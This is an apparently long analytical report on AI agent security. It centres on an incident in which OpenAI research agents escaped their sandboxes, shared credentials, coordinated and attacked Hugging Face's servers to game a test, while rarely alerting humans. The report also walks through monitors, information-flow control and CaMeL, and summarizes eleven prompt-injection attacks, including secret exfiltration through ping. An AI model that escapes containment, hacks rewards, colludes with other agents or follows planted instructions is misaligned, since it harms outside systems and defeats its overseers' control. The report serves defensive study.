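OpenAI and METR also give different impressions of the agents' scruples. OpenAI quotes several agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". METR also found refusals, but concluded that ethical doubts very rarely changed what agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human or reporting the behavior elsewhere, and none of those agents tried.

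METR's investigation is only a partial check on OpenAI's. OpenAI chose the dates METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information from METR's report. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, the safeguards and OpenAI's response. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR did test whether its evidence was complete by trying to trace a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. It concluded that its transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

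A harder problem is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's misleadingly labeled change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR saw no specific case of the model lying but could not rule it out.

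### Misconfiguration, slow response or misalignment?

On one reading, ordinary configuration mistakes caused the incident. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had published a service that let anyone run code in its sandboxes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Dubach, on a personal blog, writes of the escape from OpenAI's network that "An allowed dependency became an Internet path." The agents' behavior can also look like ordinary work. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

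This reading doesn't explain enough. The package service and Hugging Face's servers had previously unknown flaws, so a careful review of the settings would not have found them all. An open service also doesn't explain why agents continued after writing that the attack was outside their task.

Others blame OpenAI's response to the warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led it to act sooner. A quicker response might well have prevented the attack, but that does not explain why agents given a spreadsheet or a hacking test kept looking for ways out of their sandboxes.

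Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, sees a deeper problem and calls the incident "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. A comment on the post suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped them do so. But a model that breaks into a company to get a test score is misaligned even if it has no larger ambitions, because it uses means its developers did not intend.

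Some of the behavior METR observed is hard to explain as each agent pursuing its own task. Agents asked others that were nearly out of time to run experiments likely to make those agents fail, so that the rest could learn about the scorer. Several agreed and wrote that they were doing it for their peers or the "collective". They might have developed a new goal, or they might have been extending the cooperation that OpenAI had rewarded in training. METR did not investigate where the behavior came from.

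OpenAI's later tests suggest that the tendency may be easy to suppress in other settings. Adding the software and standing instructions from its commercial products made a model, in the best case, at least 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI does not name the model it tested. OpenAI had stopped running the research model on July 25.

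The repair of July 5–6 helps decide between these readings. OpenAI's staff corrected the settings and blocked the flaw they knew about, but within two days agents had found another way out. The security fix was incomplete, because the rebuilt service still had outside access. Still, the misconfiguration reading does not explain why the agents tried again. Misalignment best explains that, although the security failures let them reach another company.

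### What the two fields share

A security engineer and an alignment researcher would agree on much of what OpenAI had to change, including limiting the agents' authority. An agent that only needs to install packages should not be able to leave files where other agents will find them, whether the worry is an intruder who steals its credential or the agent's own persistence.

Both fields also assume that components will fail. In the new design for its research network, OpenAI assumes that any task, service or machine may have come under hostile control. Alignment researchers likewise assume that training can fail. OpenAI is training models to stop when a task is broken, but it also uses software to read their reasoning in case that training fails.

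Both fields test their work by attacking it. Security testers look for a way through the network, while alignment testers look for situations where a model misbehaves. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its research network regularly, and to search for kinds of misbehavior that existing tests miss. ExploitGym showed that tests of dangerous abilities also need to be contained.

Security and alignment also both use layered protection. Two controls that each stop 99% of attempts together let through one in 10,000 if they fail independently, but as many as one in 100 if the same flaw defeats both. OpenAI's controls depended too much on the package service, which supplied software, provided a route to the internet and gave supposedly isolated agents a way to communicate. METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol carried a similar risk, because a model that cooperates too readily with other agents may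 also read their transcripts too charitably.

### Where they differ

A security team usually wants to know who might attack. To Hugging Face, the attacker was an unknown outsider, and the company reported the break-in to law enforcement. The attack had come from OpenAI's own test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A security team can defend a server without settling whether anyone intended harm, but an alignment researcher has to explain how the attack arose when nobody wanted it.

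The agents' influence on one another is a concern for both security and alignment. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system because its task did not authorize it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent with similar aims. By July 13, agents had started signing messages cryptographically to guard against impersonation. A signature can show which agent wrote "GO", but not whether that agent had the right to authorize an attack.

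Security judges a system largely by its worst case, while alignment research often measures how a model typically behaves. METR says OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If it launched 20,000, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were 3.5% of them. If agents had been 100 times less likely to attack, seven would still have done so.

An alignment researcher could fairly call that a great improvement. A security engineer would point out that a single agent found the 14 credentials and designed the first malicious dataset, so seven might be enough for an attack. But the attack grew as hundreds of agents shared their discoveries, and seven agents might never have found one another.

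Security and alignment also rely on different evidence. OpenAI could connect its agents to the break-in through matching credentials and server names, and JFrog, which develops the package service's software, could reproduce the flaws and check the patches. This evidence doesn't explain why the agents acted as they did. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. That requires the agents' reasoning, training records and, ideally, reruns with one thing changed.

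The needs of security and alignment can conflict. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so METR had the model's transcripts but could not run it again. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the most direct test of any theory about why the model had attacked.

Hayum and colleagues noted that engineers can repair a program more precisely than a model. OpenAI blocked the agents' route to administrator rights within about a day of discovering the intrusion. Retraining a model takes longer, but if it succeeds, it can prevent attacks on flaws nobody has discovered yet.

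Patching and retraining overlap somewhat, because developers also patch reward hacks one at a time by repairing the task or the scorer. OpenAI says such repairs have dealt with the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still get through as tasks become more complex. OpenAI could also have removed or clearly labeled the unsolvable ExploitGym tasks, which would have required neither a security patch nor a new model.

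Security and alignment differ most over whether an allowed action can be a failure. The agents wrote their first notes in May with a credential that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability. A monitor that compared each request with the agents' permissions would have approved every note. OpenAI also trains agents to communicate through a tool designed for the purpose, so whether this behavior is unwanted depends on the setting.

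A security team can write a stricter rule once somebody foresees the problem. Alignment research tries to produce an agent that can infer from a test's purpose that it should work alone. The manufacturer could face a small version of this problem if it gave its fifty invoice agents a shared folder for notes. One agent might use the folder to ask another, which is allowed to edit purchase orders, to change an order to match a difficult invoice, and neither agent would exceed its permissions.

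### Would fixing one cause have been enough?

The answers below assume that a security fix closes the weakness at one link, while an alignment fix removes the patterns listed for that link from every agent from then on. Answers marked "Observed" are based on what happened after someone fixed a cause or an agent refused. The others are conjecture, because nobody can repeat those months with one thing changed.

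| Link | Fixing only the security cause | Fixing only the alignment cause |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in May | **Observed:** Withdrawing the shared credential in July was not enough. Agents found another way to write to the service. | **Conjecture:** Probably would have stopped the chain, because agents would have reported the missing file or given up. |
| Internet access in May | **Observed:** The restrictions added in July delayed agents by about two days. **Conjecture:** Removing all outside access would probably have stopped them. | **Conjecture:** Probably would have stopped the chain, and training would have had less bad behavior to reinforce. |
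| Administrator rights in June | **Observed:** OpenAI blocked this route in July, and the chain continued. | **Conjecture:** Probably would have stopped the chain, if agents had given up on tasks they couldn't solve. |
| New board and internet access on July 8 | **Conjecture:** Probably would have stopped the chain, if the rebuilt service had had no outside access. | **Conjecture:** Probably would have stopped the chain. OpenAI's later tests offer some support, but they measured a different setup. |
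| Modal customer's sandbox | **Conjecture:** Probably not. Agents already had internet access, though the sandbox made the attack easier. | **Conjecture:** Probably would have stopped the chain, since agents that weren't trying to cheat had little reason to go on. |
| Hugging Face credentials | **Conjecture:** Probably only a delay. Agents had found six other exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. | **Conjecture:** Probably would have stopped the chain, if the fix had reached every agent searching for credentials. |
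| Attack on Hugging Face's servers | **Conjecture:** Closing one flaw might not have been enough, because agents found several on July 11. | **Observed:** Refusals by some agents did not stop the attack. **Conjecture:** A fix in nearly every agent would have. |
| Spread through the network | **Conjecture:** Would have limited the damage, but the break-in had already happened. | **Conjecture:** The same. |

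Removing the package service's outside access is the only security fix that looks likely to have stopped the attack chain, and that depends on whether isolation can contain such capable models. OpenAI blocked agents' access to the service on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

An alignment fix looks better in the table partly because assuming one means assuming that a harder problem has been solved. Engineers can block a known route in a day, but nobody knows how to remove reward hacking from every copy of a model. A fix that works on only some copies may achieve little when agents can share what they find. On July 11, some agents declined to join the attack, and at some point a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but hundreds of others carried on.

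## Which unwanted actions can permissions and isolation stop?

OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through a package service that the sandboxes had to reach, so the way engineers had built the isolation was partly to blame. But even a flawless mechanism only enforces the policy it is given, and a policy rarely matches what the principal wants.

### Permitted but unwanted, wanted but blocked

Let P be the set of action sequences that a policy permits, and let W be the set that the principal wants. A policy can go wrong by permitting something unwanted (in P but not W), such as the deposit to the bankrupt supplier. It can also block something wanted (in W but not P), such as paying the plumber's bill, if the company wanted that.

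P and W contain sequences of actions because an action can be harmless alone but harmful in combination with others. The split $18,000 invoice is an example. A rule that limits the total paid to one supplier in a week would exclude it.

Tightening a policy means removing sequences from P. Each removal can only reduce the permitted but unwanted actions, and can only increase the wanted but blocked ones. Suppose the invoice agent attempts 500 payments in a month, and the finance staff would reject ten of them if they looked closely. With invented numbers, the manufacturer's choices might look like this:

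| What the agent may pay without approval | Unwanted payments permitted | Wanted payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Up to $2,000 | 4 | 120 |
| Up to $2,000, approved suppliers only | 2 | 150 |
| Nothing | 0 | 490 |
| Up to $10,000, if the order and delivery match and the supplier's bank details are at least 30 days old | 3 | 25 |

The first four rules are listed from least to most strict, so each step down the list lets fewer bad payments through but blocks more good ones. The last rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than the $2,000 limit because it uses facts that help separate good payments from bad ones. Schneider noted in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that rules written in an application's own terms can fit least privilege much better than rules about files and processes, which often only approximate what people want.

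A blocked payment isn't always lost, since the monitor can pass it to a person. Staff then spend time on these payments, and they may become careless when they have to approve 120 a month.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching

Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches one run of a system and halts the run when the next step would break the policy. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. They don't know what the system will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that a policy must therefore meet three conditions:

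1. It judges each run by itself, without looking at other runs.
2. If it rejects the beginning of a run, it rejects every continuation. The monitor can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope of a good ending, because the run might stop there.
3. It rejects any bad run after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, meaning a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Once a run breaks a safety property, nothing the system does afterwards can repair the violation. In symbols, if a run σ breaks the property, there is a step *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ also breaks it for every continuation τ, where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ. No monitor of this kind can exactly enforce a policy that isn't a safety property.

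Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The manufacturer could similarly forbid the agent from emailing outsiders once it has opened the price list. The monitor only has to record whether the agent has opened the list.

"The agent must eventually pay every valid invoice" is a liveness property, meaning a requirement that something good eventually happens. It isn't a safety property, because no finite run can prove that the agent has broken the rule. However long it has delayed, it could still pay tomorrow. Adding a 30-day deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because an invoice still unpaid on day 31 has missed the deadline for good. But a monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce that deadline, since halting the agent on day 30 wouldn't get the invoice paid. So such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, as Schneider showed,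 but not all of them.

### Why information flow and intent fall outside

Suppose the company's bank balance is secret, and a supplier asks when it will be paid. The agent answers, "Friday." If the agent would have answered "next month" with a lower balance, the supplier has learned something about the balance, even though nothing in this run looks secret. Detecting the leak requires comparing this run with another in which only the balance is different.

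Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2010) develops a theory of security policies that can depend on all of a system's possible runs together. A policy about single runs is a set of acceptable runs. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. For example, noninterference is a hyperproperty requiring that changing the secrets never changes what outsiders can observe.

Tightening permissions removes possible runs, which never breaks a safety property but can create a leak. Suppose the agent chooses between "Friday" and "next month" by tossing a coin, so its answer reveals nothing about the balance. If an administrator then blocks "Friday" whenever the balance is low, the system has fewer possible runs, but an answer of "Friday" now proves that the balance is high. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, one advantage of explicit policies is that narrowing the permitted actions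 preserves all earlier exclusions. That is true of forbidden actions but, as this example shows, not of secrets.

A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as one that bars the agent from emailing suppliers after it has read the balance. This rule is a safety property, but it also blocks many harmless replies.

Intent is even harder for a monitor to check, though Schneider did not discuss it. Suppose the agent reads an email with new bank details, updates the supplier's record and makes a payment. The company wants this if the supplier has changed banks, but not if a fraudster wrote the email. The monitor observes the same steps in both cases, and comparing runs doesn't help because the difference lies outside the computer. If the company has staff call the supplier and record the answer in the system, a monitor can block any change of bank details that lacks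 a recorded call.

When the problem is the agent's own aim, there may be no fact to record that distinguishes an unwanted action from a legitimate one. An agent hiding a mismatch in a purchase order might make exactly the same edit as an agent correcting a typing error. A company can forbid all edits to purchase orders, but it can't write a rule that allows only the honest ones.

### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

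A sandbox limits what an agent can do, regardless of what it is trying to do. The manufacturer could confine the invoice agent to its mailbox, the accounts database and the payment service, and block every other connection. If the sandbox worked, the agent could not attack a stranger's server, whether an email, an error or a bad goal led it to try. But it could still pay the wrong supplier, because it needs access to the payment service to do its job.

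The checks also have to run with higher privileges than the agent, or the agent may be able to change them. Pirch and colleagues report that all four open-source agents they studied enforce file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. An attacker who takes over that code therefore has the same privileges as the check. The agents' setup files also contain security advice, but it only influences the model, so later text can override it.

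A common objection is that a capable enough agent will escape any sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the OpenAI incident shows isolation was incompletely implemented and doesn't prove it is ineffective. That is a fair reading of the incident, but it is less reassuring about future ones because, as the paper acknowledges, isolation is hard to build and validate when it depends on large, general-purpose services, and most companies depend on several.

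Narrow permissions limit what an agent may do with the systems it can reach. A useful permission often depends on the details of a request. For example, it might allow payments only to account numbers already in the supplier database. Add-ons such as skills make it harder to work out the right permissions in advance. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill only describes how to do a job and the model chooses the tools as it goes, so the same skill can lead to different actions with a different model or task.

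*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests permissions by inserting a harmful tool request directly, as if the model had already gone wrong, and measuring whether the surrounding software stops it. The test therefore suits misaligned models as well as attacks, and its result depends little on how well the model resists manipulation. Such tests still need a comparison without protection. One attack, which tried to remove a user, failed every time even with the protection off, so its failure with the protection on is not evidence that the protection works.

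### Labels and how they spread

Information-flow control follows data after the agent has received it. Each piece of data carries a label that records where it came from or who may see it, and software updates the labels as the data moves. The examples in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) use two labels, "untrusted" and "secret". A value computed from an untrusted email and a secret bank balance carries both. When the agent acts, the software checks the labels against rules, which can, for example, prevent untrusted data from affecting where a payment goes or secret data from being sent in an email.

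In an ordinary program, software can track which inputs each line used. A language model processes all its text together, and nobody can yet reliably tell which parts affected an output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says the only safe assumption for now is that the output carries every label on its input.

If the invoice agent has read Supplier A's email and Supplier B's price list, even a reply to A that says "Thank you for your invoice" carries the label for B's prices, so a rule against sending those prices to A will block it. After a morning's work, everything the agent writes may carry every label, so the labels no longer separate harmless messages from leaks, a problem researchers call label explosion.

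The paper suggests three lines of research. Labels could record how much an output depends on each source, not just whether it does. Software could remove one source, run the model again and check whether its action changes. Researchers could also trace the influence of each source inside the model. With the second method, if the agent writes the same thank-you note without the price list, the note probably reveals nothing about B's prices. But the software would have to repeat the test for many sources, and random variation in the output would make the runs harder to compare.

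A company can also make exceptions. Declassification releases selected secret information, as when the agent tells a supplier its own payment date. Endorsement treats selected untrusted information as trusted for one purpose, as when an employee confirms new bank details. Each exception needs careful authorization. Garby and colleagues describe Fides, an earlier system with an optional exception for values with only a few possibilities, such as yes or no. They object that a reviewer can't tell from one run whether releasing such a value was harmless or a leak.

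### How CaMeL keeps the plan away from the data

Another way to limit the mixing is to keep any single model from reading everything. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), has one model write the plan and another read the untrusted material. Willison (2025) explains the system in detail in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and traces it to his own 2023 proposal for a pair of models.

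Suppose the finance manager writes, "Pay the invoice Hansen sent this morning if it matches our order." With CaMeL, the work would go roughly like this:

1. A privileged model reads the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that will fetch the email, extract the details, look up the order, compare the amounts and pay.
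2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns the order number and the amount in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although, unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't grant access by themselves.
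5. Before paying, the interpreter checks the policy for the payment tool. The policy might accept an amount from an email but insist that the account number come from the supplier database. If a value fails the check, the interpreter refuses the payment or asks a person.

Willison's original proposal covered the separation in steps 1 to 3. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that, even with this separation, an attacker who can't change the plan can still corrupt the data it uses, for example by getting the quarantined model to return the wrong recipient address for a confidential document. They added the tags and policies to deal with this.

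The separation provides control-flow integrity, meaning that nothing in the email can add a step to the plan. If the program contains no line that changes bank details, no email can make the agent change them. The separation doesn't prevent what researchers call branch steering, where an email affects which of the planned steps the agent takes. For example, a supplier who states a false amount may cause the agent to follow the "doesn't match" branch.

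CaMeL's separation mainly defends against outsiders. It trusts the privileged model, which might misunderstand "Clear the backlog before Friday" or have learned a bad goal in training. The trusted model itself would then produce a faulty plan, and only the policies on individual tools could block it.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

In AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks that CAISI used, an attack succeeds if planted text makes the agent carry out the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Other groups have since compared CaMeL with other systems and with unprotected agents.

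The most detailed comparison is *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026). They split AgentDojo's tools among several agents under one coordinating agent and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setup.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
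| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.5's zero without protection is weak evidence that the model is safe, because these attacks were fixed in advance and CAISI's experiments showed that tailored attacks can work much better. The zeros with CaMeL mean more because the planning model writes the plan without seeing the email, so even a cleverly worded email shouldn't be able to add a step.

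*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for a single agent using CaMeL, with no successful attacks in 629 attacked tasks. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. SecureClaw lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, but it also lets a few more attacks through. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL and comes from the developers of a competing system, so the gap may be smaller if CaMeL is better tuned.

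Much of the lost usefulness comes from the privileged model having to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to document the format of every output in advance. On another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. So the loss may keep shrinking as models improve at planning.

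An agent using CaMeL cannot do some tasks, however good its planner is. If the manager asks the agent to follow a supplier's instructions for registering on a new website, the steps are in untrusted material, and CaMeL does not allow the agent to take its steps from there. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly accept this trade-off between capability and security. Their designs protect agents by preventing them "from solving arbitrary tasks".

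Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any tool policies, so their figures show the drawbacks of the separation alone. Policies add to those drawbacks. When Garby and colleagues turned on CaMeL's policy checks in AgentDojo's banking tasks, its success at legitimate work fell by half. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defenses that only filter text or add warnings to the model's instructions, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

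### Later systems and the gaps they found

The attacks that still succeeded in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests all exploited the boundary between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked three cooperating agents, each running CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first agent fetched the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction, and correctly treated them as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

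Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Any system with two or more agents and at least one untrusted tool can turn data into instructions if users can ask one agent to pass on what a tool returned. Schneider showed that combined monitors enforce every policy that each one enforces, but his result doesn't apply here because his monitors all watch the same system. Each copy of CaMeL watches only one agent, and none keeps track of where a request came from before it arrived.

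Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't read. It stopped every attack in the paper's tests, but reduced the task success rate on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The manufacturer would need something like this if one copy of its agent read invoices and another prepared payments.

CaMeL writes its plan as a program before acting, so *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) can map every path the program could take and check the paths against rules before any tool runs. This method can check some liveness properties. For example, the manufacturer could require that whenever the agent puts an invoice on hold, it later releases the invoice or passes it to a person. If a path lacks that step, the software returns the faulty path to the planner and requests a new plan.

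This doesn't conflict with Schneider's result, because he excluded mechanisms that analyze a program before it runs. The check assumes a loop might repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. It can confirm that a plan includes a request to release the invoice, but not that the accounts system will be working when the request arrives.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. In a simplified version of one, a program starts with a public note saying "rich" and erases it only if the bank balance is low. When the balance isn't low, the program skips that step, so CaMeL never marks the note as secret, although the note now reveals that the balance is high. An outsider could exploit this only if the plan happened to contain such a pattern, but a planning model with aims of its own could write one deliberately.

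Their own system tracks labels through every operation. They proved that it satisfies a form of noninterference, using software that checks each step of the proof. An agent built on it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. Despite the proof, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

CaMeL works best with tools that have clear names and inputs, but many agents use a screen and mouse instead. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for these agents by having the planner prepare for whatever might appear on the screen. Plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four in AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks. Planted text couldn't add new steps to the plan, but a fake cookie notice in an advertisement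 could still lead the agent to an attacker's website, because the plan already included clicking on cookie notices.

### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on AI products and tools and identifies the security principles that each one broke. Two of these principles, complete mediation (checking every request) and tamper resistance, match Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. Secure information flow keeps secrets from reaching untrusted places and untrusted material from gaining authority. Another principle, the "human weak link", is that a design must account for people who misconfigure it or approve things they don't understand.

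| Attack | What happened | Principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | A planted message led Copilot to hide private data in a link. | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, exposed ports | The coding agent made its files publicly reachable. | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, secret leaks | The agent sent stored credentials to an outside server. | Least privilege, information flow |
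| ChatGPT memory | A false memory made the app send out the user's later conversations. | Tamper resistance, information flow; the detailed account adds least privilege |
| Amp | The coding agent changed its own security settings. | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek | A file made the user's browser give away access to the account. | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output controlled the window that displayed it. | Complete mediation, information flow |
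| ChatGPT Operator | The agent copied personal details from one website to another. | Information flow, human weak link |
| Cursor | A support ticket led the code editor to leak secrets. | Least privilege, information flow; the detailed account adds complete mediation and tamper resistance |
| Claude Code | The agent leaked secrets through a harmless-looking command. | Least privilege, information flow |
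| AI ClickFix | A web page talked an agent into running malicious commands. | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

The Claude Code case shows how a sensible rule can fail. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often works on a developer's own computer. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file telling the agent, when it read the file, to collect secret keys from another file. Anthropic had anticipated that an agent might try to send data away, so it required human approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers.

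The attack sent secrets out using ping, a command that developers use to check whether a server is responding. Before ping contacts a server, the computer has to look up the server's name, and that lookup carried the secrets. Ping was exempt from approval, so the developer saw no request.

The agent had more privilege than it needed, since few coding tasks require permission to run every command with any input. It also sent information from a file of secrets to a server that nobody had approved. A sandbox that restricted all outgoing traffic, including name lookups, would have blocked the leak without judging each command. Requiring approval for ping would have blocked it too, but it would also interrupt developers who were only testing a connection.

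All eleven attacks broke secure information flow, but that principle is broad enough to cover almost any attack in which outside text gains control of an agent or data leaves without permission. The paper's summary lists least privilege as broken in six of the eleven, which is more informative. The attacks may not be typical, because ten of them come from one security blog, Embrace the Red, which is also among the authors' affiliations.

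All eleven cases involve an outside attacker, so they are weak evidence about model errors or misaligned aims. The paper acknowledges that several of the defenses it recommends depend on unsolved problems. To stop Devin from exposing its files, for example, a company would need to know which network ports each task requires.

### From ordinary language to a policy

One of these unsolved problems, which CaMeL also leaves open, is how to turn ordinary language into a correct policy. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that frequent requests for approval can tire people until they approve everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still finds it hard to think such policies through.

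Suppose the finance manager tells the invoice agent to "pay our regular suppliers promptly, but be careful with anything unusual." Someone has to define "regular" and "unusual" before software can enforce this instruction. A regular supplier might be one the company has paid at least three times in the past year, but that would exclude the firm that services the furnace every second winter. Each definition produces a different P, and the manager may not know which is closest to W until the agent gets a payment wrong.

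A language model could write the policy, and some systems already work this way. The authors object that these systems generally don't verify the result. A fixed monitor would then enforce a policy that might be wrong, and would do so perfectly. They set out three problems for researchers:

- **Defining the terms.** The policy needs agreed meanings for words such as "sensitive" and "trusted", which the original instruction rarely provides.
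- **Checking the match.** The written instruction and the formal policy should allow the same actions in every situation the agent could reach. Ordinary language is ambiguous, so any automatic check of this will sometimes be wrong.
- **Limiting the error.** The method of translation should come with a bound on how far the policy can depart from the instruction, and it should be able to update the policy as the task changes.

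Progress on the second problem may depend on restricting how people phrase their instructions. The manufacturer could give its manager a form with fields for payees, amounts and dates. That would make the policy easier to check but would also bring back some of the rigidity of the old invoice program.

### From a policy to a place to enforce it

A correct policy can still be hard to enforce because the software enforcing it may not be able to identify what the rule refers to. This mismatch is called the semantic gap. Traditional computers reduce the gap by dividing enforcement among layers. An operating system controls which files a browser may open, while the browser, which has more information about websites, controls which site receives which cookie. An agent turns a broad request directly into tool calls, with no intermediate layers to interpret them.

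In the Claude Code case, the rule was about sending data to unknown places, but the software enforced it by checking command names. The gap between the rule and its enforcement is wider for agents that use a mouse, because it is hard to tell from a click alone what it will do.

The invoice agent's bank payments are the easiest of its actions to check. A payment request has separate fields for the amount and the account, so a monitor can compare both with the policy without understanding the invoice. The rule "Never tell one supplier another supplier's prices" is harder to enforce because no single field shows whether the agent is revealing a price. The agent could put the price in an email, an attachment or the reference line of a bank transfer, and it could round the number or describe it in words. The manufacturer would have to check all of these routes with software that can recognize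 a price however it is expressed.

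## How far can a model be trained to stay within its authority?

Software has trouble enforcing the rule against telling one supplier another's prices, because the invoice agent can express a price in so many ways. The manufacturer therefore depends partly on the model to understand and follow the rule. This is a model-level safeguard, one that relies on the model's training or its judgment of a request. Permissions and sandboxes are system-level safeguards, which work outside the model.

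### What developers train for

Many developers train a model to rank instructions by source, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. Instructions from the company that built the agent outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in an email or a web page. Training presents the model with conflicts between these sources and rewards it for obeying the higher-ranking one. If the invoice agent's standing instructions allow only staff to change bank details, then after this training it should ignore a supplier's email asking it to change them.

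Training makes the model tend to follow this ranking, but nothing in the software enforces it. This works only if the model recognizes where each sentence came from, so an attacker can try to defeat it with an email that looks like a message from the developer.

Developers also train models to resist planted instructions. They can collect known attacks and reward the model for finishing the user's task without obeying them. OpenAI goes further by using an AI agent, GPT-Red, to attack the model during training. The scoring must also reward legitimate work, because a model could otherwise learn to resist attacks by ignoring every email, which would make it useless.

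An agent that resists outsiders can still overstep its authority on its own. To discourage this, OpenAI penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions in training, and teaches its models to get the user's approval before steps such as purchases. An agent that meets an obstacle should look for a permitted alternative, or stop and report that it couldn't finish. Careless scoring can undermine this habit, because if an honest report of failure gets no credit, a false claim of success scores at least as well.

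### Injection resistance in 2026

Developers publish test results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an internal test in which GPT-Red hid instructions in outside material. Astra resisted 99.79% of the attempts, compared with 96.23% previously, so failures fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about two. Astra also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions.

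Gray Swan ran an outside test with 1,810 attacks chosen from its competitions in early 2026. The attacks covered coding, tool use and computer use, and aimed at harms such as data theft and unauthorized payments. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time against Astra, and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested Astra with safeguards enabled, so the 8.5% reflects those safeguards as well as the model's training.

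The repeated-attempts formula helps compare the two tests. If Astra had a 0.21% chance of failing on each independent attempt, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded nearly three times as often, perhaps because people had already shown that they worked elsewhere.

Both results may overstate how well Astra resists attacks. OpenAI's internal test used the same kind of attacker as Astra's training, and Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions held months before Astra's release, so nobody had tailored them to it.

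### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps attackers to tailor their attacks to a defense. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

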